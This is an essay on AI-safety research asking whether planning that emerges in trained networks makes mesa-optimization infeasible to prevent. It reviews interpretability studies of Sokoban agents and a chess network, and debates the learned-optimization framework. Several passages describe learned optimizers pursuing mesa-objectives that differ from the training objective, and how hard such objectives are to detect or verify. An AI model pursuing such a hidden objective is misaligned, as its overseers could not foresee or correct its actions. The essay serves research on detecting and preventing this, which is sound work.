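# Whether planning that emerges in training makes mesa-optimization infeasible to prevent

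## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network learned from reward alone, without a built-in planner or model of the game. The researchers found that its internal activity contained a plan for where the boxes would go, and that changing this plan changed the network's moves.

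Results like this one bear on a debate in AI safety about mesa-optimization, the possibility that training a network to score well on one objective produces a network that pursues an objective of its own. If planning can appear without anyone asking for it, then perhaps systems that plan toward ends nobody chose will appear in the same way, and designers cannot realistically prevent them. This inference has several steps, and the quality of the evidence varies widely among them.

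### Optimizers, planning and search

The vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Designers of a machine learning system do not write its behaviour by hand. They choose a score, the base objective, and a procedure that adjusts the network's parameters to improve that score. This procedure, usually gradient descent, is the base optimizer. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer: when it runs, it searches among possible outputs or plans for those that do well on some objective. The objective it searches by is the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is Greek for "below", as "meta" is for "above".)

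Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches using an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system", so good results alone do not qualify it. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, a network may win at a game by following rules that gradient descent found during training, without doing any searching itself. To show that the network is a mesa-optimizer, one has to find both a search and an objective inside it.

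Where there is a mesa-optimizer, one optimization sits inside another. Let θ stand for the network's parameters and π for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. On the simplifying assumption that the network finds the best policy by its own lights, Hubinger and colleagues write the relation as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right].$$

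Training selects on the left-hand expression, which scores the policy and not the mesa-objective directly, so the two objectives can differ as long as they lead to the same behaviour on the training data. For example, if an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the agent may head competently for the furniture.

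Planning, a looser notion, means choosing the present action or word by using an internal representation of later ones and their consequences. Bush and colleagues require that the agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. Look-ahead is a weaker condition, met when the network represents and uses future steps along at least one line. Search is the strictest of the three, since the network must generate several candidate plans, evaluate them and select the best.

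Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches using a represented objective, so an experiment can find planning without establishing mesa-optimization. The network may never compare alternatives, or it may compare them by rules of thumb that don't amount to a represented objective. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that a chess network represents its own later moves and relies on them, but the study examined one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares several. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as only a sequence of future actions and reserves "search" for generating and comparing plans. Under these definitions, a network can hold and follow a plan without having searched for it.

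### Probes and interventions

Researchers can't recognise a plan by looking at a network's raw numbers, so they usually begin with a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and predicts some fact from them, such as the direction in which a box will next move. Bush and colleagues compared their probes with others that saw only the game board. If the probe on the activations does far better, the network probably computed the fact itself, rather than the probe working it out. In a causal intervention, researchers then change the activations and observe the output. They may overwrite the activations with those from a different input (patching), set them to zero (ablation) or push them in a chosen direction (steering). If changing "up" to "left" in the plan makes the agent push the box left, the network was using the information.

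A probe that successfully predicts a model's future outputs from its activations does not show that the model is planning, because activations can carry information that later parts of the network do not use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its future outputs, even though the model would not be planning.

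The gap also shows up in measurements. One probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on their Sokoban network predicted the agent's own future steps with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs to 100) of about 72, but editing the activations along that probe changed the agent's action accordingly in only about 7 percent of cases. A second probe, for the movements of boxes, scored 86, and edits along it worked about half the time. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a clearer gap in language models completing rhyming couplets. In the largest models of all three families they tested, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Yet replacing the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme redirected only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, which remained available to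 them.

A weak effect from an intervention is only moderate evidence that a network does not use the information a probe has found. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that they edited one square of the board at a time and left contradictory information about the other squares in place, which may have made the network malfunction.

### The argument and the reply

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

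1. Planning has arisen in networks that nobody built to plan and that nobody rewarded for planning as such.
2. It arose because it improves performance on the base objective.
3. Training will put the same pressure on useful general systems.
4. Measures that remove the pressure, or remove the means to plan, cost too much or fail.
5. Planning of this kind is mesa-optimization, or grows into it.

Therefore preventing mesa-optimizers is unrealistic.

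The argument is a reconstruction. A search of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum found no published version of the whole inference, although several writers defend parts of it.

The first four premises are about planning and the conclusion is about mesa-optimizers, so premise 5 has to connect them. Its two halves have different consequences. If the planning already observed is mesa-optimization, then anything that defeats attempts to prevent planning also defeats attempts to prevent mesa-optimizers. If the planning only grows into mesa-optimization, a designer could instead tolerate planning and try to block the growth, and premises 1 to 4 don't show that this would fail.

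The main reply is that networks do plan, but their planning is shallow, tied to one domain, and not in the service of any coherent objective. The post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests that current networks probably contain heuristics like the quick judgments of experienced game players, which come from years of explicit calculation and approximate its results without repeating it. Experiments also support this reply. Hanna and Ameisen found that even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead when they complete couplets. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

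The reply is mainly an objection to the claim that present planning already is mesa-optimization. It is weaker against the claim that such planning will grow into mesa-optimization, because we can't infer much about more capable networks from today's unless we also know why the planning has stayed limited. Even today's planning is not obviously "shallow", since the Sokoban probe for boxes could predict their movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. It is also hard to show that a network has no objective by failing to find one.

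### Three senses of "infeasible"

The conclusion can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

In the strictest sense, preventing mesa-optimization is infeasible only if no design or training method could do it. The claim is false in that sense. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer. They also note that a simple set of rules plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce an optimizer for that game. These examples offer limited reassurance, because people don't hope to build general assistants from lookup tables, but they show that the argument has to be about systems people want.

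In the second sense of "infeasible", prevention is possible but sacrifices too much capability. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, a LessWrong post about making AI safe when developers build it with roughly current techniques, states this most clearly. It concludes that competitive safety schemes "must deliberately create misaligned mesa-optimizers" and then find a way to align them. A commenter on the post drew a distinction that this argument needs. A task may benefit from agent-like computation, so that avoiding it significantly reduces performance (the commenter suggested by more than 20 percent). Or training may produce such computation by accident, in which case avoiding it need not reduce performance much. Premise 2 asserts the first, but planning could emerge in either case.

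Whether a scheme is too uncompetitive to adopt also depends on what other developers are free to do. According to the post, an uncompetitive scheme could still be useful if lobbying or activism kept more competitive, unsafe systems from being built or deployed, though this would be hard.

In the third sense, prevention is infeasible because nobody could verify that a measure had worked, even if it had. Hubinger and colleagues saw two obstacles in 2019: researchers could interpret neural networks only to a limited degree, and the field had no general and precise definition of "optimizer". The experiments described above have reduced the first obstacle somewhat, but they work best when researchers have a good guess about what to look for. In Sokoban, researchers can guess that a plan will consist of directions attached to squares, but it is much less clear what to probe for in a general system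 whose possible objectives are unknown.

The second and third senses can each hold without the other. A lookup table is easy to verify but useless for most purposes, while an inexpensive change to the training signal might prevent mesa-optimization without anyone being able to confirm it. Prevention that can't be verified may be little more useful than none to a developer deciding whether to deploy a system, but the lack of verification doesn't prove that prevention fails.

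### Who holds which premise

Premise 1, that planning arises without being asked for, has the best support. Bush and colleagues say they have mechanistic evidence that agents can learn to plan through model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward without being given a model of its environment. Taufeeque and colleagues agree that such a network represents a plan and acts on it. Jenner and colleagues call their chess result an existence proof of learned look-ahead. It is a less clear example, because the network's training data came from tree searches run with an earlier model, so it was trained to match a planner's output. Hanna and Ameisen find simple planning in language models, and it becomes more reliable as the models get larger.

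Premise 2 is disputed. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that search is advantageous in varied environments, where fixed rules cannot cover every case. The opening post of the LessWrong discussion *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?* argues instead that search uses computation and memory that a network of fixed size could have used for a better policy, so gradient descent will tend not to select for it. One commenter answered that a network could learn heuristics and use them to search far more efficiently. The participants came to recognise that they were partly disagreeing about the meaning of "search". In the post, it means evaluating many candidates before returning one, while some of the post's critics use it for any general method of solving problems.

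*Agency As a Natural Abstraction* states premises 3 and 5 most strongly, describing mesa-optimization as the natural answer to any sufficiently difficult training objective. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term "mesa-optimization", are more cautious. They assume the conceptual half of premise 5, that search gives a system enough structure that one can expect it to have a coherent objective. They call this assumption reasonable, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

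Premise 4 is the core of the prosaic alignment post, but the post's author has since retreated from its strong form. In the comments, the author conceded that the dilemma would not arise if learning to predict text reliably produced systems that are not agents. According to a later update, this seems to have mostly held for pretrained language models. The concession does not cover models trained further by reinforcement learning. Another participant proposed training a question-answering system jointly with the main agent so that the two improve together. A newsletter summary posted in the same thread judged it reasonably likely that this would stay competitive and still prevent mesa-optimizers, provided the alignment scheme worked. Hubinger and colleagues write that it might be possible to prevent mesa-optimizers, and that the conditions that produce them are very poorly understood.

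Researchers at FAR.AI, the organization behind the second Sokoban study, explicitly connect their work to mesa-optimizers, but their agenda does not commit them to the conclusion that prevention is infeasible. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, describes a long-term agenda of detecting mesa-optimizers automatically, understanding their goals, and modifying those goals or the planning procedures. This agenda deals with mesa-optimizers that already exist, and someone who thought prevention entirely feasible could pursue it as a safeguard. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* (2023), a talk about an earlier stage of the same programme, Garriga-Alonso treated it as an open empirical question whether models acquire long-term goals at all. He hypothesised that a network would hold candidate plans together with evaluations of how good each one is, and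 that probes could detect these. The Sokoban study he later co-wrote looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one.

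## Planning in game agents trained without a planner or a world model

The best evidence for premise 1, that planning arises in networks nobody built to plan, comes from one puzzle game and one family of networks. Researchers understand this case unusually well because they have read the networks' plans, altered them, and traced much of the computation that produces them.

### The game and the network

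In Sokoban, an agent moves one square at a time around a grid and tries to get every box onto a target. It can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can trap a box and make the level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid whose outer squares are walls. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for finishing the level. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues used in 2024, it also loses 0.1 points per move, so shorter solutions score better. These rewards don't depend on how the agent chooses its moves.

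*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its memory has the same shape as the board. Later researchers have mostly studied DRC(3,3), which has three layers that each store 32 numbers for every square. The numbers in a layer form 32 sheets, called channels, that each cover the whole board. A layer updates each square by combining the numbers at that square and its immediate neighbours, using small grids of weights called kernels, which are the same for every square.

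Before each move, the network runs its three layers three times. If $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board at move $t$ and $s_t$ is the content of the memory, then

$$s_t = f_\theta\big(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is one pass, or tick, through all three layers. This gives nine layers of serial computation per move. The network also starts each move from the memory that the last one left behind, so a computation can continue over many moves. A final block turns the memory into a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the reward still to come. The whole network has about 1.3 million parameters.

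Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\big(g_t - v_\theta(h_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is what the agent has seen so far, $a_t$ is the move it made, $g_t$ measures the reward that followed, and $v_\theta(h_t)$ is the network's estimate of that reward. Training makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than the estimate, and less likely if it led to less. Nothing in the formula trains the network to predict the next board or to compare plans.

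Guez and colleagues used the network's behaviour to judge whether it planned. They argued that a planning agent should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99 percent of unseen levels from the standard set. Its performance fell by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four. When the networks were trained on just 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percent lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 percent for a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick.

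To test whether extra time to compute helps trained agents, the researchers made them stand still for up to ten steps at the start of an episode. The DRC agents then solved about 5 percent more "medium" levels, which are levels that an earlier network had failed ten times in a row. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve.

### Reading and rewriting the plan

Behaviour like this could still come from many good rules of thumb, so Bush and colleagues looked inside the network. They trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million moves and guessed that it would store any plan in its memory square by square. For each square they defined two facts about the future: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each value is one of the four directions or "never". Nobody can tell the right value until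 the episode is over, so a probe that gets it right early on has predicted what the agent will do.

Each probe had only 160 parameters and took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. The probes still did far better than probes given the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares to a probe's input barely helped, which suggests that the network stores the information about each square at that square.

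Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions over the board and found that the directions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor to a target, which would have failed because the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind it. Over the following ticks, the decoded plan switched to a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues interpret such revisions as signs that the network evaluates its plans. They chose the examples and designed the levels by hand, so we can't infer from them how often the network revises a plan this way.

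In a more systematic test, the researchers held the agent still for five steps (15 extra ticks) in 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each tick. The decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did. The board did not change during this time, so the improvement must have come from the network's own computation.

To find out whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in others they were for a box. They made 25 designs of each type and turned them into 200 levels by rotation and reflection. They then took the vector $w_k$ that a probe uses to recognise a value $k$, such as "left" or "never", and added it to the memory $g$ at a chosen square:

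$$g' = g + w_k.$$

They wrote "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rate at each layer, with vectors from random probes for comparison.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
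| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors made the agent take the long way in roughly 30 percent of cases, so part of the effect may come from merely disturbing the network. For box routes, the margin over random vectors is fairly modest at the first layer and very large at the third.

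These levels were easy, and the plan might have mattered less on difficult ones. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on the hardest standard levels, where edits to a box's planned direction worked about half the time. Many of the failures seem to have come from edits that would have pushed a box somewhere it could not easily leave. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5 percent. In most cases, once they stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it formed a better one and followed it. So the plan guides the agent's moves, but the network keeps recomputing it from the board.

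### Time to think

Bush and colleagues also asked when the plan appears in training. They saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more levels the agent solved if it first stood still for five steps. The two measures rose together. Alone, this would be weak evidence, since many things improve at once as a network gets better at a game. It is stronger alongside the interventions, which show that the agent uses the plan.

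Taufeeque and colleagues followed training for much longer, about two billion steps. Making their fully trained network stand still for the first six steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percent, largely because it avoided greedy moves. On levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. This earned the point for the box but often blocked the rest of the solution.

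Most of the benefit from extra time developed within the first 70 million steps of training. On hard levels it then grew a little more, until about 200 million steps, and levelled off. On medium levels it slowly shrank. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that it shrank because the network was getting better at taking time when it needed it, rather than because it was replacing planning with rules of thumb. An agent that already takes enough time would gain less from an enforced wait.

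There is good evidence that the agent takes extra time to plan. It sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They counted 13,702 such loops on the medium levels, most of them starting within the first five moves. Training did not remove the habit, even though every move loses points. Pacing can still be worthwhile, because a two-move loop loses only 0.2 points, while a wrong push can forfeit the 10 points for finishing.

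If pacing gives the agent time to plan, its plan should be poor when a loop begins and improve quickly during the loop. On hard levels, the probe for box movements had an F1 score of 51 at the start of loops, against 68 at comparable moments outside loops. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 outside them. The ranges overlap, so some loops may be accidental.

The researchers also made the agent wait. Six forced waiting steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early loops. In another test, when the agent was about to begin a loop, they made it stand still for the same number of steps. In at least 60 percent of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 moves or more. Finally, they trained new networks that could choose to wait, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agents waited, while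 the total number of steps they spent in loops or waiting stayed about the same.

So during training the agent, whose only available actions were moves, learned to get more computation in a way nobody had designed. However, the network may not represent that it is pacing. A probe for this reached an F1 score of only 31, compared with 13 for a probe that always answered yes.

### How the network builds a plan

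*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines how the network from the 2024 study makes its plan. The plan can be read without probes, because 59 of the network's 96 channels directly carry information about future paths. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square downward. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes must cross the same square at different times and in different directions.

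To test whether these channels matter, the researchers erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute its value from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this difference, since erasing 37 of them chosen at random still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

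This invented board has a single box and is small enough for a reader to follow the algorithm by hand. Everything outside the grid is wall.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | floor | agent | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | box | floor | wall |
| **3** | floor | floor | wall | floor |
| **4** | floor | floor | floor | target |

Some kernels start paths by responding to boxes and targets and switching on the path channels next to them. At the box on b2, both "down" and "right" become active. "Up" and "left" may also become active, but we can ignore them because they lead away from the target. Next to the target on d4, "right" becomes active at c4 and "down" at d3. Only the push right from c4 is possible, because to push a box down from d3 the agent would have to stand on d2, which is a wall.

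Other kernels lengthen each path one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Kernels that continue in a straight line have larger weights than kernels that turn, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight. On this board, "down" spreads from b2 to b3. At b4 the path reaches the bottom edge and turns, which activates "right" there. "Right" also spreads backward from c4 to b4, where the two paths meet. The plan is now to push down from b2 and b3, then right from b4 and c4.

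The extension kernels encode how a position changes with each move. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a transition model. The designers did not give the agent a model of the game, but it learned part of one in training.

**Pruning dead ends.** The other route goes right from b2 and stops at c2, because d2 and c3 are both walls. Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The kernels that extend paths also carry these negative values back along them, from d2 to c2 and then to b2, which weakens the activation for "right" at the box. The path that began above the target, at d3, fails in a similar way.

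To test this pruning step, the researchers changed the negative values near one wall on a larger board to positive ones. The network then kept the bad path and planned a route straight through the wall. In repeated tests on cases from 512 levels, the change prevented pruning about 85 percent of the time in the long-range channels and 49 percent in the short-range ones, where negative values also have other uses.

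**Choosing.** At each square, the short-range channels for different directions inhibit each other. Suppose that after pruning, "down" has a value of 0.6 at b2 and "right" has 0.2, and that each loses half of the other's value. Then "down" falls to 0.5 and "right" falls to −0.1. The real network has many more weights, but the principle is the same. A small lead therefore grows until only one direction remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when the researchers removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" inhibit each other.

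**Acting.** Another set of channels computes the path the agent must walk to make the pushes, and further channels extract its next move. On the board above, the agent pushes the box down twice, steps left and down to get behind it, and pushes it right twice. These six moves earn 11 points and lose 0.6. If the agent had gone to a2 and pushed right first, the box would have been stuck on c2 for good. After each move, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the plan just carried out.

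This account also led to a successful prediction. In 2024 the team had adapted the network to boards larger than those it trained on, but it failed on zig-zag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more. The path-channel study found that plans faded as they grew longer. When the researchers then multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25.

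Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of inhibition, so the algorithm does not seem to be an accident of one run. The main network had this inhibition pattern after 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of training.

The account is still incomplete, because twenty-one channels have no clear interpretation and Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the network decides when to leave one box and move another. Sometimes a small and seemingly irrelevant change to a level changes which plan the network chooses. The researchers also call the agent a mesa-optimizer, but that is correct only if the strengths of the competing paths amount to an objective, and knowing the mechanism is not enough to settle whether they do.

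### How far the planning was unrequested

Nobody rewarded the DRC for planning, gave it the rules of Sokoban or built a search procedure into it, so premise 1 holds to that extent. But its designers, Guez and colleagues, wanted networks that could learn "powerful but unspecified planning procedures", and chose games in which an agent cannot memorise the right move for each position. They compared several designs, and later researchers studied the one that performed best. Because people selected the DRC for behaving like a planner, it is not a representative sample of trained networks.

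The design also suits the game. Whether an agent can push a box depends only on a few nearby squares, and the rule is the same all over the board. The DRC's kernels also look at nearby squares and apply the same computation everywhere, and its memory has a place for every square. Such a network can probably learn a rule for adding one square to a path more easily than a network that also has to learn the board's layout.

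Guez and colleagues' comparison gives some idea of how much network design matters. All the networks in the table trained on the standard Sokoban levels for a billion steps.

| Network | Relevant structure | Test levels solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Grid-shaped memory, repeated computation | 99 |
| ResNet | Works on the grid, no memory | 96 |
| CNN | Works on the grid, no memory | 92 |
| I2A | Built to simulate future states | 84 |
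| Flat LSTM | Memory without a grid | 74 |
| ATreeC | Built to resemble a search tree | 57 |
| VIN | Built to resemble a planning algorithm | 56 |

The flat LSTM could also carry a computation from one move to the next, but it did much worse than networks that worked on the grid without any memory. Suitable spatial structure therefore seems to matter more than memory for success at Sokoban. The three networks with built-in planning machinery did worse than the plain grid networks, so the DRC's success does not come from resembling a standard planner. However, a network may reach a score of 96 percent in the game with or without planning.

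Planning does not appear to depend on the exact arrangement of three layers and three ticks. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC with nine layers and one tick, and in one with one layer and nine ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found that even the smallest version, with one layer and one tick, had a plan and paced, though it was worse at predicting distant moves. Both groups also found signs of a plan in a ResNet, which has no memory to carry a plan from one move to the next.

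Changing the game is a harder test, and there is less evidence from other games. Bush and colleagues report evidence that a DRC agent plans in Mini PacMan, where the player collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. In the version that Guez and colleagues describe, the ghosts move partly at random, so an agent cannot work out the whole future in advance the way it can in Sokoban. But Bush and colleagues call their probing results for this game preliminary. Mini PacMan is also played on a small grid, like Sokoban, and the network's memory again has the shape of that grid.

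Guez and colleagues also trained the DRC on five Atari games chosen for their emphasis on planning. It beat all previous scores on three and was competitive on the other two, but the researchers did not look for plans inside it. Bush and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it remained an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Premise 3, that useful general systems will face the same pressure to plan, therefore needs support from outside Sokoban.

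## Look-ahead in networks that compute in a single pass

The Sokoban networks had a memory, so they could improve a plan over many moves. A network without memory starts afresh on every input and runs through its layers once before it answers. It could still look ahead if its successive layers did the work that successive steps do in a recurrent network. Let $h^0$ be the encoded input and $f_l$ the computation in layer $l$. Then

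$$h^l = f_l(h^{l-1}), \qquad l = 1, \dots, L,$$

and the network reads its answer from $h^L$. In a board game, an early layer might register where each piece can go, a middle layer might work out what one of those moves would make possible, and a late layer might use the result to favour the first move of the sequence. The number of layers limits how many such steps fit into one pass. Each layer also has its own weights, whereas the DRC reuses the same weights at every tick, so a rule that helps in several layers has to develop in each of them separately.

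The clearest evidence that trained networks use their layers this way comes from chess.

### Leela and the searches it learned from

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, which takes one position and returns a probability for every legal move. It plays well even without the search. A bot running a slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

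Leela's network is a transformer, like a language model, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, and Leela keeps 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares. Each head computes 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, which set how much information one square takes from another. At the end, the network scores each move using only the numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. To affect a move's score, anything the network has computed elsewhere on the board must therefore reach one of those two squares before the last layer.

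Like the DRC, the network has a design suited to its game. Each square comes with an encoding of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, so the network does not have to learn the geometry of chess from scratch.

Leela's developers trained this network on the results of Monte Carlo tree searches that used an earlier model. Such a search explores possible continuations from a position, evaluates where they lead, and uses those evaluations to select the best first move. The network learned to match the search's output when given only the position.

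Leela's training scored only the network's answers, not how it reached them, and a large enough collection of rules of thumb could in principle have given the same answers. But the training targets came from a procedure that does look ahead, so if a sacrifice wins two moves later, the target favours the sacrifice. It is hard for a network to match such targets reliably without some representation of what follows. Leela is therefore weaker evidence for premise 1 than the Sokoban agents, but better evidence that a network can learn some of a planner's look-ahead from the planner's results. This means that removing explicit search from a system does not necessarily remove the planning.

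### Finding a move that has not been played

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that would be hard for a network to evaluate without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and filtered them using a chess network much smaller than Leela, with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10 percent and Leela gave each at least 50 percent. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

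The researchers count half-moves, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's next move. In one puzzle, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The first two moves alone lose White a knight, so the knight move makes sense only because of the checkmate on the third.

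To test whether Leela uses information about such later moves, the researchers altered each position by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose alterations that made the winning move bad according to Leela but hardly affected the small network's output. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the numbers at one square, in one layer, with those it had computed for the altered position.

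In the knight puzzle, the two inputs differed only at h6, so overwriting that square had the largest effect in an early layer, as expected. In the middle layers the most important square was h4, where the rook would land two half-moves later. In the late layers it was g6, where the knight was about to land.

The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. The researchers measured each effect by the change in the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. Overwriting the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. They compared this with the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. That effect averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50 percent to about 37 percent.

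For the rook's future move to affect the choice of the knight move, information has to get from h4 to g6. A single attention head in layer 12 seems to move much of this information. Overwriting its output had a much larger average effect than overwriting that of any other head. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The researchers then set only this weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than a tenth of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

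Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads, out of 360, whose weights resemble the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. They are spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers, as one would expect if each layer has to learn the rules separately. In the knight puzzle, rook heads could compute what a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads that matched the piece landing there. They used puzzles whose solutions continued beyond the third move, so that the move still had consequences to compute. In 60 percent of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. So the network seems to use the way the piece would move from its future square, beyond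 just marking that square as important.

The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move. Given the landing square $t_1$ of the first move, it estimates the landing square $t_3$ of the third by

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right),$$

where $h_y$ holds the network's numbers for square $y$, and training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$. The softmax turns the scores of the 64 squares into probabilities. The formula has the same form as the one by which an attention head compares two squares. After layer 12, the probe was right 92 percent of the time. On a copy of Leela with random weights, it reached only 15 percent, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. The filtering helped make such high accuracy possible, because Leela solved every puzzle in the set and each had one clear line.

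The evidence is weaker for the opponent's reply. In 83 percent of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original ones, the opponent's piece lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. Where the two squares differed, overwriting the reply's square had no comparable effect, and most of the other effects were weaker too. In those puzzles, even the special weight in the layer-12 head mattered less than the head's other weights combined. The experiments therefore provide better evidence for look-ahead through sacrifices than for look-ahead in general.

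### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network on longer puzzles and grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The table shows how much the player's next move affects the network's current choice in three kinds of sequence. The letters stand for the landing squares of the player's current move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

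| Squares | What happens on the board | Effect of overwriting the last square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece that has just replied | Weak |

The knight puzzle is of the A, A, C kind. Cruz found effects of the fifth half-move in most of the five-move sets, and some as far ahead as the seventh, the player's fourth move in the line. The effects weaken with distance. A probe for the seventh half-move's landing square had low accuracy, but it still did better than a probe on a network with random weights.

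The layer-12 head appears to carry information from the squares of both the third and fifth moves. If a line contains the A, A, C pattern twice, the head often responds mainly to the later occurrence. This head matters most when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer is more active in longer lines without checkmate. The same layer therefore handles moves at different distances, so the network does not seem to advance by one move per layer.

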